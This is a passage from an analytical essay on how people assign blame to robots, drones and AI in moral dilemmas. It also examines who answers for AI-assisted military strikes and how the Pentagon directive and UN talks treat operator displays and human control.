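A robot's appearance may also affect how observers judge what it does. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, using a version of the trolley problem set in a coal mine. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will hit a wall. Diverting it to a side track would save the four but kill another miner. Participants read that a repairman, a repair robot or an AI either diverted the train or did not. Drawings showed the robot as either mechanical or humanoid, but the text stayed the same.

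An earlier study by the same group had found that people blamed a human more for acting, but a robot more for failing to act. In the first of the new experiments, the human received an average of 47.9 points of blame for diverting the train and 27.8 for leaving it alone. The mechanical robot received 24.0 for diverting it and 31.4 for leaving it alone. Like the human, the humanoid received more blame for diverting the train, by about 10 points.

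The table shows how much more blame each received for acting than for doing nothing. A negative number means more blame for doing nothing.

| Experiment | Participants in total | Human | Mechanical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (neutral wording) | 633 | +20.1 | −7.4 |
| Second | 941 | +18.1 | +13.4 |
| Third (with pictures) | 423 | +17.7 | −5.1 |

Malle and Scheutz conclude that people blame robots more for inaction only when the robot looks mechanical, but the evidence for "only" is weak. In the largest experiment, the mechanical robot also received more blame for acting, which the researchers describe as a failure to replicate. In the third, the difference between the human and the mechanical robot was not quite significant (*p* = 0.08). The claim about appearance depends on comparing the two robots directly, and in the first experiment that difference was not significant either (*p*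 = 0.11). The pattern also disappeared when the story described the choice as directing the train towards the single miner.

The AI had no body, yet people judged it much as they judged the human and the humanoid. This is another difficulty for the idea that a humanlike body leads people to apply human standards, because they should then have judged the AI more like the mechanical robot. Malle and Scheutz suspect that people had no clear idea of an AI and fell back on general notions of right and wrong, but they did not test this.

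Many participants would not blame a machine. In the first experiment, 35.5 percent rejected the artificial agents as targets of blame, often saying that they were only machines or that the programmers were responsible. The rate did not depend on whether the robot looked human. In the third experiment, 26 percent rejected the two illustrated robots and 45 percent rejected the illustrated AI. Having a body may make a machine easier to blame, but a humanlike body did not seem to make it any easier than another kind of body.

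### A strike that might kill a child

Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, in *AI in the Sky*, moved the question to a military setting based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. Terrorists are preparing a suicide bombing, and military and legal commanders have approved a missile strike. A child then enters the area the missile would destroy. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launches the missile or cancels the strike.

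The first of three experiments had 720 online participants. Twenty-nine percent of those who read about the AI, and 51 percent of those who read about the drone, denied that it could be a moral agent. The researchers left these people out of the analysis, so the ratings for the drone come from only about half of the people who read about it.

Among the rest, 26 percent thought the pilot was wrong to cancel and 15 percent thought he was wrong to launch. For the two machines together, the figures were 20 percent for cancelling and 28 percent for launching. People generally assigned more blame for cancelling than for launching, whether the pilot or a machine decided. After the researchers adjusted for that tendency, the pilot received 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching on a 100-point scale, while the machines received 7.2 points less. The effect was small (*d* = 0.22), and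 the blame results did not differ between the drone and the AI.

A second experiment, with 549 people, found a slightly larger difference between a pilot and an AI, of 9.6 points in each direction. In a third experiment, with 556 people, participants were told only once that the drone was autonomous, and the difference between the drone and the pilot was no longer significant.

People blamed the pilot more for holding back, whereas in the coal mine they blamed the human more for acting. Between 80 and 83 percent said that each of the three should launch, so the difference cannot be that they wanted machines to behave differently. Malle and colleagues think people see the pilot as part of a chain of command, so approval from above excuses him if he launches and makes cancelling look like defiance. People seem to see an autonomous machine as more independent of its commanders.

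To test this explanation, the third experiment included a pilot whose commanders had given him full authority to decide. An ordinary pilot received over 20 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, but the authorised pilot received only 8.5 points more. This reduction in the gap narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). All three experiments used drawings or stories of imagined events. The third described its drone only in words, so it cannot show whether people would blame a humanoid more or less.

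### From observers to operators

These experiments measured how bystanders judged someone else's decision. The findings could be relevant to operators' restraint if operators expect the same judgement and want to avoid it. A pilot who thinks comrades will blame him for cancelling an approved strike has a reason to go ahead despite doubts. Some of Campo's interviewees described similar pressures. Strikes earned respect in their squadrons, and some who disliked killing kept flying to avoid letting others down.

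A humanlike robot could also influence operators by changing who gets blamed. If observers treat the robot as an agent, they may assign it some of the blame that would otherwise fall on the person controlling it, and an operator who expects this may feel less need to be careful. But half of the people who read about the drone refused to judge it morally, and people like them may look for a human to hold responsible, starting with the operator.

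Both routes are inferences. None of Malle's experiments included a person operating or supervising the machine, so they do not show how people would divide blame between operator and machine. They also did not test whether anticipated blame would change what a pilot does. In the Brussels experiment on time pressure, participants felt less responsible when an AI advised them but did not attack more often, so feeling less responsible may not change an operator's decision.

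The case of the authorised pilot is the most useful for helping operators feel free to refuse. Commanders cannot easily change how the public sees a robot, but they can state before a mission that the operator may cancel an approved strike. If the result holds up, observers would then blame the operator less for cancelling it.

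## Who answers for a strike, and what rules ask of the display

Many of Malle's participants refused to blame a machine at all, so a person would have to answer for what it did. Law and military discipline should identify that person. Some of the rules could also affect an operator's restraint before a strike, because they cover what the operator can understand and stop.

### One strike and four candidates

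In a hypothetical case, an army uses software that watches drone video and proposes vehicles to attack. One night it marks a pick-up outside a farm. The operator's screen shows a blurred image, the label "armed group" and a score of 91 percent, and she has 20 seconds to decide. She approves, and the missile kills four farmers who were loading irrigation pipes. The designers had trained the software on video from cities, where people loading long objects at night were more often fighters than in farming areas.

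The operator made the last decision, so an investigator would probably start with her. But she believed the men were fighters, and an honest mistake of fact is not usually a war crime. Her army could still discipline her for carelessness, although 20 seconds and a blurred image gave her little chance to be careful.

Her commander chose to use the software in farmland and decided how fast operators had to work. The designers knew where the training video came from, but perhaps not where the army would use their product. If they put a clear warning in the manual, much of the blame moves to the commander who ignored it, but without one he can say that nobody told him. The state is responsible under international law for what its forces do, whoever approved the strike, and may owe compensation if the attack was unlawful. Compensation could help the farmers' families, but it would not make any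 individual explain the decision.

### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons would create a responsibility gap. He held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thought it would be unfair to blame designers for a weapon's choices that they could not predict, or a commander for choices he could not control, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

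His argument does not fully apply to the farm, because a person approved the target. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described a danger that fits the case better, the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone gives way in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame when a system that he or she barely controlled fails, which protects the system and its builders. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected and the surprised pilots failed to regain control.

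The display could harm the operator's judgement before a strike if its label and score act as a moral buffer and make her feel less responsible, as advice did to a small degree for the Brussels cadets. It could also weaken her defence afterwards, because a log showing that she pressed "approve" would make the decision look entirely hers.

### Command responsibility

Lukas Filler replies in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that any gap in responsibility comes from institutions' choices, not the technology. He compares software to a ship's crew. Under US Navy regulations, a captain who is asleep when her ship collides with another is still responsible, because it was her job to build a crew that could act well without her. Filler argues that a commander who delegates to software likewise delegates only the execution and remains responsible.

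Filler also discusses software trained in cities that misreads ordinary behaviour in the countryside. In his view, the software is working as designed, and the person at fault is whoever relied on its certification without asking whether it applied there. He shares Elish's worry about blame moving down the ranks, and describes senior leaders who escape blame by claiming that they knew or controlled too little.

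This is a good account of who ought to answer, but it does not separate disciplinary from criminal responsibility. A navy can remove a captain who has committed no crime. The criminal doctrine of command responsibility is narrower. It makes commanders liable for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. If an operator's honest mistake was not a crime, her commander is not liable for it under this doctrine, and software cannot commit a crime. In either case, a prosecutor would have to show that the commander's own decision to use the software was criminal. An army can therefore close the responsibility gap by disciplining people, as it partly did with the reprimands after Uruzgan, but the gap remains in criminal law.

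The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) places control even earlier. He distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out what their users have decided, from "will-offloading" systems, which replace the users' decisions. For example, someone who sets a thermostat to 72°F controls the temperature even though the thermostat makes the adjustments. If the room is too cold for a visiting colleague with a medical condition, the person who set the thermostat was forgetful but still had control. Wood argues that a commander can likewise control a weapon that nobody can recall, by limiting in advance what it may attack and how the army may use it.

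By this reasoning, a person who approves a strike has not necessarily decided on it. An autonomous weapon released against a column of tanks that the commander has already identified may be carrying out the commander's decision, whereas the operator at the farm added almost nothing to the software's choice. But Wood's argument explains responsibility better than restraint. An autonomous weapon can no more relent than a thermostat can notice that the visitor is shivering, and once the weapon is beyond recall, no person can relent either. Wood also assumes that the people using the weapons are trying to obey the law, which was not true of the Russian operators around Kherson.

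### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, has the most specific wording on displays. As Wood quotes it, a weapon must be "readily understandable to trained operators", show them clearly what state it is in, and give them a plain way to switch its functions on and off. The aim is to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, so it can apply to software that proposes targets to an operator.

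The display at the farm could arguably have met all three requirements. The operator could read the label, see that the software was running normally and find the key that rejected a proposal, but she had no way to learn that the men were carrying pipes. The requirements concern the state of the machine, so a display could meet them without correcting her mistake about the men. A strict reviewer could sensibly argue that understanding the software includes knowing that it was trained in cities, but the quoted words do not require that reading.

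This wording may no longer be in force, since the Pentagon's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed in early September 2026.

### Why diplomats avoid treating weapons as people

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. In 2019 its group of government experts adopted a set of guiding principles by consensus. Principle (i) is that governments should not anthropomorphise autonomous weapons technologies when making policy on them. Its purpose is to keep responsibility with people, because saying that a weapon "decided" to attack partly excuses whoever launched it.

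Diplomats still apply the idea to wording. In September 2026, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the American delegate objected to a phrase about attacks "by" autonomous weapons. The delegate argued that weapons are not persons and proposed "by means of" instead.

The principle would not stop an army from buying humanoid weapons, and it may hide part of the problem. Puscas cites Schwarz, who later co-wrote *Crimes of Dispassion*, as objecting that the Geneva talks treat technology as a tool over which its users keep full agency. Calling Holbrook's robot a tool would probably not have stopped people from deferring to it.

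### The UN text on judgement, training and interfaces

Under the experts' draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", partly by having a human assess the legal obligations, with "due regard for ethical considerations". They should train operators and commanders to understand what autonomous weapons can and cannot do. They should also prevent automation bias "as much as possible" and provide "understandable human-machine interfaces". The draft does not define "understandable" and has no provision on a weapon's appearance.

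According to Bode (2026), a presentation to a UN meeting, the measures on judgement and control appear designed to stop human control from becoming "nominal", meaning that people only seem to exercise it. The 20-second approval at the farm is a fair example of nominal control. However, the draft uses "should" for almost all of these measures and "must" mainly for duties that states already have.

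Governments then argued over the words "human control". The United States rejected them in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). By September the wording had become "control and human judgement". Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both nouns, presumably because "control" on its own could include control by software. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans would exercise the control. Turkey stated for the record, hours before the experts adopted their report on 4 September, that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control.

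The report's definition probably leaves out the farm strike. It covers weapons and components that together can carry out "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and kill "without intervention by a human being operating the system", as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Software that needs someone's approval for each attack falls outside this definition. The same equipment might be covered if it could also attack without the operator, because the chair of the talks explained that the test is what a system can do. Rules on automation bias would therefore mostly not apply to target lists such as Lavender's, even though they seem to describe the dangers of those lists well.

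The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted limits that do not depend on a display. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and restricting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that soldiers have borrowed would be off limits, since it may be carrying civilians again when the weapon strikes. The ICRC also found it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which a weapon aimed at people would not seriously endanger the wounded or those surrendering. The July draft contained neither the prohibition nor the restriction.

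### The Geneva decision of 21 November 2026

In November 2026 the treaty's parties gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an international instrument. They will wait until the drafting ends to decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Because the parties act by consensus, opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, kept treaty negotiations from starting. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

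The conference's Swiss president called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. The experts now have a mandate to draft an instrument, which they lacked before, but the same governments could block a binding version in 2028 under the consensus rule. Until then, what a display must show will depend mainly on national rules and on how strictly armies apply the existing law of war.

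### How a reviewer could test a display

Puscas's study for the UN's disarmament research institute is more specific about what "understandable" means. An interface should let operators monitor what the weapon is doing, understand the weapon's surroundings if it is far away, and override or deactivate it. Limits set in advance can fail when circumstances change, and the interface then gives operators a chance to intervene. They can control the weapon through the interface only if they have had enough training and the interface is usable, meaning that people can achieve their goals with it.

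Usability could work against restraint if the goal is to approve attacks quickly. By that measure, the display at the farm was highly usable. A reviewer who cares about restraint should count refusing a bad target as one of the operator's goals and test whether the display supports it.

Suppose trained operators review 200 practice proposals, 40 of them wrong. With display A, they reject 30 of the wrong proposals and 16 of the sound ones. With display B, they reject 12 of the wrong ones and 2 of the sound ones. Operators may find B faster and more pleasant, but it would let through 28 wrongful attacks, compared with 10 for A. Counting the rejected sound proposals also matters, because a display that made people reject everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Here, A would block 14 more lawful attacks than B, and an army can decide openly whether to accept that for the extra protection.

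A second test could begin after approval. The reviewer would change the scene while the missile is in flight, for example by having a child enter the yard, and record how many operators notice and stop the attack in time. A display that passes the first test can still do badly on this one if the video shrinks to a corner of the screen after launch.

Puscas suggests that dashboards showing part of the software's reasoning could help operators who trust it too much or too little, but warns that the added complexity can weaken human control. The reviewer should therefore run the tests with and without the explanation. Software that keeps learning would need new tests, and its operators new training, because it may behave quite differently a few months after the display passes.

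### Refusing an attack and reconstructing it

At the September talks, Pakistan's delegate argued that the text should require autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The delegate said people must be able to predict what a weapon will do and rely on it to do so if they are to judge an attack in advance, and investigators must be able to trace and explain what it did if they are to hold someone accountable afterwards. Russia objected that nobody had defined the four terms. Pakistan's distinction between what is needed before and after an attack is also useful for sorting the other requirements.

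| Requirement | Where it appears | Could it help someone hold back? | Use after a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures against automation bias | UN draft, December 2025 | Yes, if they make operators question proposals | Shows whether the army took precautions |
| Understandable interface | US directive; UN draft, December 2025 | Yes, if it also shows evidence about the target | Shows what the operator could have known |
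| Feedback on system status | US directive | Only if the fault is in the machine | Helps separate malfunction from misjudgement |
| Timely deactivation or self-destruction | UN draft, December 2025 | Only if a person can trigger it | Little |
| Limits on targets, area, duration and number of attacks | UN draft, December 2025 | Yes, when the commander sets them | Identifies who set them |
| Traceability | UN drafts, 2026 | Not directly | Records what the system did and who approved it |

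Under the deactivation rule in the December draft, states should ensure that a weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" can destroy or disable itself. The "and/or" weakens the rule, because a drone with a self-destruct timer would satisfy it even if nobody could call the drone off after seeing a man raise his hands.

Traceability is the requirement most likely to produce only a record of who pressed the button. Filler distinguishes it from accountability, which exists only when a person has to answer for what the record shows. At the farm, the log would contain the operator's name, the time and the score of 91 percent. Unless it also recorded the commander's decision to use the software there and the pace he set, the operator would become the crumple zone, taking the blame for his choices.

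A record can still encourage restraint if operators expect someone to act on it, but the Russian operators around Kherson apparently did not expect that. The December draft would therefore require states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations. In September, Russia asked the experts to delete the paragraph on these mechanisms, calling it an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs. Pakistan replied that each state would remain free to design its own mechanisms.
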